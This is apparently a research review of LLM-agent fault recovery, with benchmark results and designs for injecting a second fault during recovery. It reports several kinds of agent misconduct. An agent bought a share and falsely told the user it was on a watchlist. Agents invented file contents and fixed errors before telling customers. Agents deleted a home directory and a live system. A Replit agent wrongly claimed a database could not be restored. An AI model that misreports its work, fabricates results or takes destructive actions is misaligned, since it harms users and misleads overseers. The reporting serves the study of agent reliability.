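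| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps | Called one tool three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | | |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 | 17.6% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 | 22.2% |

Agents reported about 91% of the faults that came with an error message, whatever the message was. In 41% of the runs with a wrong value, they treated that value as correct.

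Even the 59% may overstate how often the agents detected a wrong value, since they also reported a problem in 27% of the fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded. If unfounded reports were just as common in the runs with a wrong value, the value itself prompted a report in (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the runs that would otherwise have had none. On the other hand, the judge could see only what an agent wrote, so an agent that noticed the problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. Some false data also gives no clue that it is wrong. An agent can tell that a fuel level is wrong if it exceeds the size of the tank, but a share price that is 20% too high may look normal.

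Detection barely changed when Kraishan repeated the experiment on the two Claude versions with an extra instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. In an earlier study that Kraishan cites, a short warning did help models detect silent errors, but those models only had to accept or reject a single result, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem in the middle of a longer task.

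Extended reasoning did not help either, as the reasoning models recovered about as often as the non-reasoning models they were paired with. They reported problems 9 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10 points more often. Most of the difference in reporting came from Qwen3, and three pairs are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning models.

### Two runs without a fault

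Kraishan counted an agent as recovered only if every field in the final state of the simulated services matched the final state from a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. This avoids blaming the fault for failures on tasks that the model could not do anyway.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can do the same task differently on a second attempt. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 42% for both DeepSeek models and the thinking version of Qwen3.

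Among recovered runs with timeouts, 40% did not match a fault-free run of the same task, but neither did 37% of the runs without a fault. A tester who expected every recovered run to match a single fault-free run would therefore have wrongly blamed timeouts for all of the mismatches. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate. The other three faults may have had effects too small to detect with 24 tasks, and the effect of the renamed parameter became statistically significant once Kraishan adjusted for the model.

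An agent may have several acceptable ways to finish a task, so a tester needs either a rule that accepts all of them or enough fault-free runs to measure the normal variation. This problem hardly arises in the HDFS tests described earlier, where three datanodes should hold a block after every undisturbed write.

### Why noticing is only weakly tied to recovery

In Kraishan's runs, agents that reported the fault recovered no more often than those that did not (55.6% versus 55.7%), though one would expect noticing an error to help.

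The equality is partly an artefact of pooling different kinds of fault. Wrong values made up 29% of the runs with a fault but about two-thirds of the unreported faults. They also did little damage to the final state, because Kraishan's layer falsified only what the tool returned and left the service's data intact. An agent could read a false account balance, pass it on to the user and still make every booking correctly. The unreported faults were therefore mostly ones that an agent could miss and still complete the task. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool, but often could not replace it.

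Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed a problem, which would raise an even chance to 60%. But on runs with a fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 both reported more problems than the thinking version of Qwen3 and ended more often in the expected state. Part of the second difference is unrelated to faults, since Claude's fault-free runs were also more alike. With the model also held fixed, the odds ratio fell to 1.29, which would raise an even chance to 56%, and the data cannot rule out that noticing made no difference (p = 0.098).

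A weak link is plausible for other reasons too. The message "tool unavailable" identifies the problem, but the agent may have no other way to do the job. Comparing with a single fault-free run also adds a lot of noise, which would hide part of any real effect.

*When Tools Fail* (2026), the study behind the ToolMaze benchmark, compares temporary faults with permanent ones, a difference that Kraishan did not vary systematically. It tests both kinds in visible and silent forms, in tasks that often offer more than one route to the goal. The model MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded in 55.5% of runs without a fault, 44% with a visible temporary fault, 25% with a visible permanent one, and 9% with a silent fault of either kind. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, showed a similar drop for silent faults, from 38% to between 5% and 7.5%.

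Silent faults were the most damaging in ToolMaze, although they hardly changed the final state in Kraishan's tasks. Kraishan checked the state of the services, which the false data never touched, while ToolMaze scores how the agent handled the faulty tool. An agent can also pass ToolMaze without finishing the task. At the benchmark's simplest level, when a tool has a permanent visible fault, the agent passes if it reaches that tool and then stops.

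### Resuming from the same saved error

In these experiments the tools were at fault, but agents also make their own errors. It is hard to compare how well agents recover from these, because each agent makes different errors at different times. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) solved this by saving the state just after an error and having other agents resume from it.

The researchers collected 4,568 attempts by ten models at tasks from three benchmarks: BFCL, τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated telephone or bank customer, and AppWorld, which simulates personal applications. From these they chose 129 errors. In one, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool had returned a success message. Each new agent inherited the conversation so far and the state of the services, including the damage, and continued with one of four levels of help:

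1. No help.
2. A one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake.
3. The notice, plus the location of the mistaken action.
4. A repair plan, which described the damage, a tested way to undo it if the researchers had found one, and when to involve the user.

Dokme and colleagues scored correction separately from complete recovery. They counted an error as corrected if its effect was gone at the end. A complete recovery also required the agent to finish the task and leave other protected data intact. In τ²-bench, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error.

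The 12 models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini and ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download: Gemma-4-31B, Mistral-Small-3.2, two Llama models, two gpt-oss models and four Qwen models. GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini ran on 75 of the errors.

| Help | Corrected, all models (of 1,437 runs) | Completely recovered, all models | Corrected, GPT-6.1-sol (of 75) | Completely recovered, GPT-6.1-sol |
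|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Notice | 33 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Notice and location | 33 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Repair plan | 151 | 72 | 32 | 20 |

The second and third rows address the question that Kraishan's data left open. In Kraishan's experiment, the agents that noticed a fault may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Here the researchers told the models about the mistake, and it made almost no difference to most of them. Only GPT-6.1-sol made much use of the mistake's location. Evidently the harder part was working out what the mistake had changed and how to reverse it.

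With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 20 of the 75 errors it faced (27%), the best result. All 20 were among the 37 errors for which the researchers had demonstrated a working fix, so its complete recovery rate with a plan was 54% on errors known to be repairable. Six of the 12 models recovered completely from fewer than 10% of those 37 errors. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 16% of the 75.

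Agents could not fully undo some of the other errors. In one BFCL task, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for editing the watchlist, so it bought a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The simulated broker can cancel an order but cannot delete it from the records, so Dokme and colleagues classed the error as impossible to correct. "Impossible" here means that the agent cannot restore the exact earlier state, though a real customer might be satisfied with a cancelled order.

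The requirement to tell the customer also affects the results. When GPT-6.1-sol knew only where the error was, it usually fixed it first and reported it afterwards. In repeated runs on the repairable τ²-bench errors, it completed 32 of 54 recoveries this way. If the agent had also needed the customer's consent before the repair, only two would have counted. When the agent had a plan that included asking first, the stricter rule reduced the total only from 44 to 43.

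### Damage behind a completed task

Dokme and colleagues also recorded whether each run passed the benchmark's original test of the task. In AppWorld, 84 runs passed, but the original error remained at the end of 40 of them, in some cases as a duplicate payment. Passing meant only that the requested work met the benchmark's criteria, which did not always cover the damage.

Agents also corrected errors without completing the recovery. With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in τ²-bench but completed no recoveries, because each time it failed to give the customer what they had asked for. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 16 errors and completed 13 recoveries. Counting only corrections would have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

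A correction can also be temporary. Agents with a plan corrected the error at some point in 84 BFCL runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. Ten of those 13 runs used open-weight models, and in each of the ten the agent had taken an action that the user had not requested. Nine of the ten ended with the error back in place. A check immediately after the repair would have counted all 13 runs as successes, whereas checking too early in the HDFS cases described earlier usually risked a false alarm.

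To test whether the agents' own repairs were to blame, the researchers ran a control in which their software made the correction before the agent resumed. The agents still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and in 17 of those the damage was present at the end. The correction was known to be right, so it cannot have caused the damage, which the agents introduced later while doing something else.

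Some agents never corrected the error and kept changing the affected record, for example by switching on roaming for the wrong line again or buying data for it. On the τ²-bench errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25%, while GPT-6.1-sol never did. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each further change was a mistake.

### How far the results apply to newer models

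None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026. The six models Kraishan tested are all older or smaller. GPT-6.1-sol comes closest, but Dokme and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort, so it might do better at a higher setting.

A further comparison in *SecondChance* suggests that results can date quickly. The researchers gave three OpenAI models the 18 repairable τ²-bench errors, three times each:

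| Model | Complete recoveries without help (of 54) | With a repair plan (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 20 | 44 |

The tested version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.1-sol, could do without help what GPT-5.5 could do only with a plan. In the main experiment's runs without a plan on these 18 errors, GPT-6.1-sol also told the customer about the error 74% of the time, while no other model did so more than 6% of the time.

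The improvement was smaller on BFCL. With a plan, GPT-5.5 recovered completely in 13 of 57 runs and GPT-6.1-sol in 21. The τ²-bench errors all came from 14 telephone-service tasks, and nearly all were actions on the wrong record, so the large gain there may not extend to other kinds of error. Still, the average over all 12 models is a poor guide to what a leading model can do, because most of the 12 are small or old.

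### The same error in a different place

An agent's response also depends on how the runtime presents the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, none of them among the leading models of late 2026. It used three kinds of error, each with a clear right response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the value and try again if the error message names a wrong one, and stop and tell the user if the service refuses access.

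Normally the error reaches the model as the tool's reply. The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In one, they added a sentence of guidance to the reply, such as advice to retry. In the other, they deleted the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's message, with the same guidance. Each percentage below comes from 60 conversations:

| Model and right response | Error only | Guidance in the tool's reply | Note in the user's message |
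|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B repeats the call after a temporary fault | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B repeats the call after a temporary fault | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B stops after a refusal | 2% | 10% | 0% |

For Qwen3-8B, the same note was almost useless in one place and completely effective in the other. But it made the larger Llama-3.3-70B perform worse. That model stopped after 95% of refusals when it received the ordinary error, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call.

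Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 conversations even when the note told it not to call any tool again, so the wording was not the problem. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new user message after it. This form also brought Llama-3.3-70B to 100%. It suited most models, but Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with it than with the note that replaced the call.

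Because the guidance states the right response, these results show how well the models follow advice, not whether a model could diagnose the error on its own. They also do not measure the risk that a retry duplicates an action, because Woo and colleagues tested only tools that read data in this part of the study.

The researchers then built the third form into an inference engine, the program that runs a model. The engine has to recognise errors from their wording, and in ToolMaze it gave the right guidance for only 30% of visible errors and wrong guidance for 4%. The success rate after visible errors still rose by 14 percentage points for the smaller models and by 10.5 for the larger ones. The engine made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Woo and colleagues suggest that one better step may not be enough to change the final state of a long task.

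A test of an agent's recovery rate therefore measures the model and the runtime together. Llama-3.3-70B would have looked either reliable or hopeless after a refused request, depending on one choice in the runtime's design.

### A fault inside the model

Faults can also occur in the model itself. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) simulated memory errors by changing two bits in one of a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. They tested the mid-sized models Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

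The damage sometimes caused a badly formed tool call. The agent still completed the task in 24% to 26% of these runs with the Qwen models and in 3% with Granite. It recovered either by trying again after detecting that its action had no effect, or by comparing its call with the tool's description and correcting it. When the model instead repeated a single token (a word or part of a word) until it reached its output limit, the agent never recovered, because the test software ended a run once the agent stopped producing valid actions.

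The damaged weight stayed in use throughout the run, so the model had to recover while it still had the fault that had caused the error. The HDFS client with faulty memory had a similar problem when it reported one good copy after another as corrupt. An agent's runtime could pass the task to an undamaged copy of the model, but these experiments did not include that step.

### When the response does more harm than the error

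None of these studies directly measures whether an agent's response does more harm than the original error. To measure this, a researcher would have to compare each run with one in which the agent stopped after the error, and put a value on the damage in both. In the Gemini CLI incident, the response clearly did more harm, since stopping would have left Gupta with all the files and one missing folder.

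The closest experimental evidence comes from Woo and colleagues' test of a coding agent, Qwen Code. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. In one version the service refused access, which an agent can handle harmlessly by telling the user. When the engine passed on the ordinary error, the agent had no data but still wrote a result file in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B, so it must have invented the contents. With the engine's note, it wrote no such file in 12 runs and reported the problem every time.

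An invented result is arguably worse than a missing one because somebody may use it. However, the sample is tiny, and both models are small by current standards.

In *SecondChance*, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 25 AppWorld runs, but in four of those runs they also damaged other data that they were supposed to leave alone. Dokme and colleagues did not compare the size of that damage with the original error, and Trofimov and Novikov did not make that comparison for the harmful recoveries they found.

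In real incidents, the harm can be far out of proportion to the initial error. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model than most of those in the experiments, made an error during a routine backup. While trying to undo the error, it mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused a coding agent to misidentify which systems were real. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates but erased the live system. The owner, Grigorev, restored the data with help from AWS. He later blamed the decision to let the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which had removed the checks that should have stopped it.

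Such cases reach the news because they went badly, so we cannot tell from them how often agents make matters worse. They do suggest that cleaning up is dangerous, since undoing an error often means deleting or overwriting data, and the agent may already be wrong about what is there.

An agent can also do harm by misreporting whether its error can be undone. After an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed a database, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring an earlier version was impossible. ITPro reports that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data.

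## Injecting a second fault while an agent is recovering

The recovery experiments described so far mostly gave an agent one fault or one mistake, and its other tools kept working. In practice, the backup tool may be down too, or the connection may drop again while the agent is checking what the first error did. Several studies have put more than one fault into an agent's run, but none compares the same recovery with and without a second fault, so they do not show how much harm a fault during recovery does.

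### Studies with several faults in one run

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on booking meetings and flights, handling support tickets and processing orders. At each tool call, the test software decided independently whether to inject a fault, at a nominal rate of 15% to 20%, so a second fault could occur during a recovery, but only by chance. The paper compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures before trying again.

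| | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Faults met | 47 | 52 |
| Faults recovered from | 38 (81%) | 35 (67%) |
| Extra tool calls per fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Gupta attributes the difference to ReAct's simpler retries. Another possible reason is that Reflexion's recoveries took longer and so were hit by more second faults. At the nominal rate, another fault would have hit roughly 8 to 11 of ReAct's 47 recoveries and 13 to 17 of Reflexion's 52. The difference could also be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +31 percentage points.

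AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that alters the language model's replies, such as by cutting them short or replacing them with a server error. It can alter one reply, every reply, each reply with a 30% chance, or the first three replies. With the last setting, an agent that retries after the first bad reply gets two more with the same fault. Of the tool's eight "compound" faults, three combine two changes, such as cutting off a reply and marking it as having reached the length limit. The other five each make one change, such as replaying an earlier reply.

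AgentChaos reports that compound faults lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 86 percentage points. The largest drop was in MapCoder, in which a planner, a coder and a debugger work in a fixed order. A single early fault lowered the share by up to 84 points in such pipelines, so one badly placed fault can do about as much damage as several combined.

Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, tested teams of agents under three kinds of disturbance, separately and all together. They stopped agents at random, garbled the agents' instructions, and garbled the messages that agents passed to each other. These are the success rates of two of the systems on one set of programming tasks:

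| System | No faults | Agents stopped | Instructions garbled | Messages garbled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |

MA-Mesh replaces an agent that stops or performs badly. A further fault could hit the replacement, but the researchers did not time any fault to hit it.

It is unclear whether the disturbances made each other worse. Tested separately, the three lowered EvoMAC's success rate by a total of 55 percentage points, while all three together lowered it by 48, which suggests that they did not. But if each disturbance had independently removed its own fraction of the successes, EvoMAC would have kept a success rate of about 30%, and it kept only 24%. The results also varied a lot between repetitions, with a spread of about 12 points on the 24% figure.

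*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) injected faults in the same proportions as developers report them. Most of these faults are permanent, so a retry usually fails too. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models tested, gpt-oss-120B, did not keep a larger share of its score than gpt-oss-20B.

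*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also lets a fault recur. A retry after a temporary fault, such as a timeout, succeeds half the time, and a retry after a permanent fault never does. The fault stays with the tool it first hit, so a different tool still works.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, come closest to testing faults during recovery. In some of their episodes, one tool is blocked from start to finish, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. The equivalent tool can fail too. Every call to an unblocked tool has a 26% chance of a visible error and a 14% chance of returning wrong data silently, until the episode has used up its allowance of random faults. The researchers varied that allowance:

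| Random faults allowed per episode | Allowed in a row on one tool | Success, original model | Success, trained model with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% |

(The advice is a text in the prompt that lists alternative tools, rules for recovering, and how often episodes have succeeded after each kind of error.)

The trained model did 8 points worse when a tool could fail twice in a row rather than once. This may be because its retries began to fail, but the total number of faults also rose, and more faults anywhere in the task would lower the success rate.

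### The argument from distributed systems

The case for injecting a second fault while an agent is recovering comes from databases and file systems. Recovery puts a system in states it rarely enters otherwise, so ordinary tests miss the bugs in those states and randomly timed faults seldom expose them. In the CrashFuzz experiment, for example, only targeted injection found the bugs that took two faults to trigger.

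Agents make far fewer calls than HBase makes disk and network operations, so a random fault is more likely to occur during an agent's recovery. Suppose an agent has 30 tool calls left after a first fault and uses 3 of them to recover. A second fault at a random call will interrupt the recovery 10% of the time. A tester would then need about 2,000 runs to interrupt 200 recoveries, compared with 200 runs if the second fault always occurred during recovery.

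If faults instead occur independently with probability p at each call, the chance that at least one hits a recovery of r calls is:

1 − (1 − p)^r

With a 5% fault rate and three calls, this gives 1 − 0.95³ = 14%. Other illustrative values are:

| Chance of a fault per call | Recovery of 1 call | 3 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |

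The recoveries in Kraishan's experiment were short, averaging 0.5 to 1.9 extra steps. If those steps were the whole recovery, then at a 5% fault rate a second fault would hit about 3% to 9% of recoveries.

So random faults reach an agent's recovery fairly often, at least when the fault rate is high, but they are inefficient for testing a particular moment. If a test needs one specific call out of the 30 remaining and one specific kind of fault out of ten, a random choice gets both right once in 300 runs on average.

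A more serious objection is that a model, unlike ordinary code, has no fixed error handler that a tester can check once and then trust. An agent that mishandles a second fault 10% of the time will pass a single test 90% of the time, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The 92% figure from Yuan and colleagues' study does not support the argument either, because it measures mishandled errors rather than second outside faults. The 15 bugs in Gao and colleagues' study that needed a new crash during recovery to trigger them are more relevant, but they come from systems without a language model, so we cannot use them to predict how often an agent will fail.

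The argument is much stronger for the agent runtime, which is ordinary code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and practitioners' records and concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. It also describes tests that kill the worker at five points in a task, including after an outside action but before it is recorded. A tester can use methods like PreFail's on the runtime almost unchanged. For the model, the argument shows only that well-timed faults reduce the number of test runs needed. It gives no reason to expect any particular failure rate.

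### Dependent pairs in an agent's run

In FATE, two faults form a dependent pair if the injection point for the second appears only after the first. This definition is too strict for agents, because their runs differ even without a fault. Suppose an agent at the shop's order desk calls `save_order` and gets a timeout. It may then call `find_order` to check whether the order went through, but it may also call `find_order` in some fault-free runs as a precaution.

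We can say that a fault at `find_order` depends on the timeout if the agent calls `find_order` much more often after a timeout than at the same point without one. Suppose it does so in 35 of 50 runs with the timeout (70%) and 4 of 50 without (8%). Then the timeout causes (70 − 8) ÷ 70, or about 89%, of the calls that follow it, assuming it never prevents a call the agent would have made anyway.

The tester must also describe the second injection point in a way that still works when the agent takes a different route. "The first call to `find_order` after the timeout" is more reliable than "the seventh call", which may be part of recovery in one run and ordinary work in the next. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that accepts rules of this sort, which can tie a fault to a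 phase of the work, an agent or a type of call. The paper's experiments injected one delay per run, but a tester could define recovery as a phase and target it.

### Where to aim

A recovery by the order-desk agent offers at least four targets:

| Target | Possible second fault | Mistake it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| The retry | The second `save_order` call also times out | The agent keeps retrying and creates duplicate orders |
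| The fallback tool | The backup tool rejects the order | The agent reports success anyway, or gives up although another route remains |
| The check that confirms the repair | `find_order` returns an old list without the new order | The agent saves the order again |
| The undo step | `cancel_order` removes a duplicate, but the reply is lost | The agent also cancels the good order |

The runtime's own ledger is a target too. The studies above mainly covered the retry and the fallback tool.

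The check deserves more attention because the agent relies on it to decide what to do next. A false result can cause a duplicate order in an otherwise successful recovery, without any error message. The undo step is risky for a similar reason. If the agent cannot tell whether the cancellation worked, both repeating it and leaving it alone may be wrong.

Bench2Robust cannot produce the lost reply in the last row. In its simulation, a call that returns a visible error never takes effect, so repeating it does no damage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. A test of the undo step needs to return the same error message both when the cancellation failed and when it worked but the reply was lost.

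### Telling when recovery begins and ends

To inject a fault during recovery, a tester has to know when the agent is recovering. Each of the three ways to find out has a weakness.

One way to detect recovery is to compare the run with fault-free runs, as PreFail does when it subtracts one set of injection points from another. This is noisy for agents, since Kraishan found that two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Making the model less random helps, but does not solve the problem. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the model always choose its most likely next token and paired each of 250 faulty runs with a fault-free run of the same input. When a message between agents was delayed by about 15 seconds, the faulty runs measured anywhere from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than their fault-free pairs. The comparison is also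 hard to make during the run, when the tester needs the result.

The tester can also check the state of the outside services. Recovery ends when the order exists exactly once, and a program can check this without interpreting the agent's output. But the state may not show when recovery begins. If `save_order` times out before changing anything, the database looks the same before and after the error. The state can also become correct before the agent has confirmed it, and in *SecondChance* some agents repaired an error and later undid the repair. A correct state is therefore a good sign that recovery succeeded, but the tester can be sure only at the end of the run.

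The third way is to label each step as recovery or ordinary work. *Sentry* (2026) describes a language model that judges whether an agent has recovered from a failure. Under the model's instructions, an agent has recovered when it has stopped the faulty behaviour and is making progress based on what it has observed, but not if the same pattern continues or the recovery relies on unsupported assumptions. Such labels can reflect the agent's intentions, which the state of a database does not show.

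However, even a fairly accurate labeller will produce many false alarms when recovery is short. Suppose that it labels 86% of steps correctly, and that 3 of 30 steps are recovery. It will flag about 2.6 of the recovery steps and 3.8 of the other 27. Nearly 60% of the flagged steps would then be ordinary work. (The 86% is borrowed from the agreement between Kraishan's judge and Kraishan on a related question, so the calculation is only illustrative.)

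Combining simple rules, a database check and human review avoids most of these problems. The tester injected the first fault, so they know exactly when it occurred. They can choose the target for the second fault with a simple rule, such as "the first call to `find_order` after the timeout", and check the database to see whether the recovery succeeded. Only unusual routes then need labels, and a person can review those.

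None of these methods works if the agent misses the first fault. An agent that accepts a false stock level carries on with the task, so there is no recovery to interrupt. In Kraishan's experiment, this happened in 41% of the runs with a wrong value. The remaining runs are not a fair sample of all runs with a wrong value, because the agent may have noticed the easier cases. Starting with first faults that produce an error message is simpler, because agents noticed these about 91% of the time.

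### A design that isolates the second fault

A tester can measure the effect of a second fault by saving a recovery and continuing it in different ways:

1. Inject the first fault and let the run continue until the agent is about to respond. Save the conversation, the state of the services, and the runtime's records and pending requests.
2. Continue from the saved state several times with no further fault, and equally often with a second fault at the chosen target.
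3. Run the same task without the first fault and save the state before a similar call. Continue from there with and without the same kind of fault.
4. Compare the loss in step 2 with the loss in step 3.

Step 3 is the control. Any fault can lower the success rate, so the comparison with step 3 shows whether a second fault does more harm during recovery than during ordinary work.

Parts of this design already exist. *SecondChance* has different agents resume from the same saved error. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives every method the same tasks and schedule of faults. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the tools' replies in a fault-free run, then replays them with exactly one reply changed.

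With automatic retries, a Llama model passed all ten of Mazumder and Lia's timeout tests, up from three. But AgentCheck injects only one fault at a time, so nothing interfered with the retries. Repeating the tests with a second fault during the retry would show whether the improvement lasts when the tool stays down for longer.

The control fault has to closely match the fault injected during recovery, because the harm a fault does depends heavily on where it occurs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed messages in teams of agents. In one group of tasks, two of the three team structures still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing a tool's result. When the lost message carried the evidence to the agent making the final decision, neither structure ever succeeded. A control fault at a harmless point would therefore make recovery look too fragile, and one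 at a critical point would make it look too robust. To avoid this, both faults should hit the same tool, when similar work depends on the reply and about the same number of calls remain.

Some planned faults will never fire, because the agent may not make the expected call. Zhou and colleagues count only the faults that reached their target and record the others as not applied. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, no fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs meant to have one, and leaving those out raised the measured loss from 60% to 67%. If the tester saves the state at the start of recovery, the main comparison should include every continuation, whether or not the second fault fired. Leaving out those where it didn't fire would compare only the agents that reached the target with all the agents in the other group. Saving the state just before the target call ensures that the fault fires, but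 the results then apply only to recoveries that reach that call.

The task must also remain possible after both faults. If the second fault removes the last route to the goal, the agent should stop and say so, and a test that counts this as a failure measures the tester's choice of faults. A scripted solution can show that a route remains. Step limits can also distort the results, because a second fault uses up steps. In Kraishan's experiment, 25% to 32% of runs with a single fault reached the limit, compared with 23% of runs without a fault. A generous limit would prevent the tester from mistaking a lack of steps for a poor recovery.

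### One interaction, worked through

Suppose that the tester continues each of the four versions 200 times. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Saved state | No further fault | Further fault | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| During recovery | 160 succeed (80%) | 100 succeed (50%) | 30 points |
| During ordinary work | 180 succeed (90%) | 150 succeed (75%) | 15 points |

The interaction effect is the difference between the two losses:

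(80 − 50) − (90 − 75) = 15 points

So the fault costs 15 points more during recovery than during ordinary work. If all 800 continuations are independent, the standard error is:

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 200] = √(0.6875 ÷ 200) = 0.059

That is 5.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 26.5. The data would support the claim that recovery makes the fault worse, but not a precise estimate of how much worse.

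The 200 continuations are probably not independent, however. If they come from 50 tasks with four continuations each, continuations of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. The tester should then calculate one interaction for each task and use the variation between tasks to calculate the standard error. If the 50 interactions have a standard deviation of 45 points, the standard error is 45 ÷ √50 = 6.4 points, and the interval widens to about 2 to 28.

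The result should also be checked as a ratio, since the MA-Mesh figures led to different conclusions depending on the method. Here both methods show that the further fault does more harm during recovery. It leaves 50 ÷ 80 = 63% of the successes during recovery and 75 ÷ 90 = 83% during ordinary work.

Smaller interactions take many continuations to detect. The tester would need about 2,200 continuations of each version, or 8,600 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 5 points, even if the continuations were independent. That is practical for short simulated tasks but not for tasks that take an agent hours. Placing the second fault at random would require even more continuations, because it would hit a three-call recovery only one time in ten.

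The design can also separate the effect of recovery from the effect of an earlier fault. An agent that has already dealt with one error has a longer conversation to read and may have used up some of its retries. The tester can add runs in which the second fault arrives after recovery has ended. If the second fault does as much harm in those runs as it does during recovery, the cause is something the first fault left behind.

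The tester should also calculate the same interaction for duplicate orders and false reports, because a second fault may increase them without changing the success rate.

### Second faults in training

Developers already train agents to recover from single failures. *PALADIN* (2025) describes 50,000 training runs, 80% with failures and 20% without. A stronger model supplied the recoveries, which include retries, alternative tools and orderly stops. *ReTerm* (2026) uses about 10,000 recoveries in which a teacher model takes over after an agent fails at a command-line task. In both papers, the agent learns by imitating these examples.

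*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a method for training an agent on its own attempts. When the agent makes an error, the method adds feedback on what went wrong and has the agent try several recoveries from that point. This raised Qwen3-8B's error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points. A trainer could add a second fault to some of those recoveries with little extra work, since the method already generates them.

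Such training could teach an agent not to assume that a backup tool works, to check again after an interrupted repair, and to keep track of which routes it has tried. Aiming the second fault at recoveries can also give the agent more practice than raising the overall fault rate, while most of its calls still work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a small model tolerated occasional random tool failures during training, but learned more slowly and less steadily when 10% of calls failed. Even at that rate, a random fault would hit only 27% of three-call recoveries.

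Agents may learn to give up during this training. Chen and colleagues included tasks that the agent could not complete because every useful tool was blocked, so the right response was to hand the case to a person. They gave no reward for stopping because they worried that agents would learn to stop too early. Even so, the agent handed over 33.3% of episodes after the impossible tasks were added, up from 23.7%.

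That rise does not prove that the agent gave up too easily. Impossible tasks made up 10% of the episodes in one later phase of training and 25% in the next. If the agent had handed over all of those and still 23.7% of the rest, it would have handed over 31% of all episodes in the first of these phases and 43% in the second. A trainer would need separate handover rates for possible and impossible tasks to know whether the agent had learned to tell them apart.

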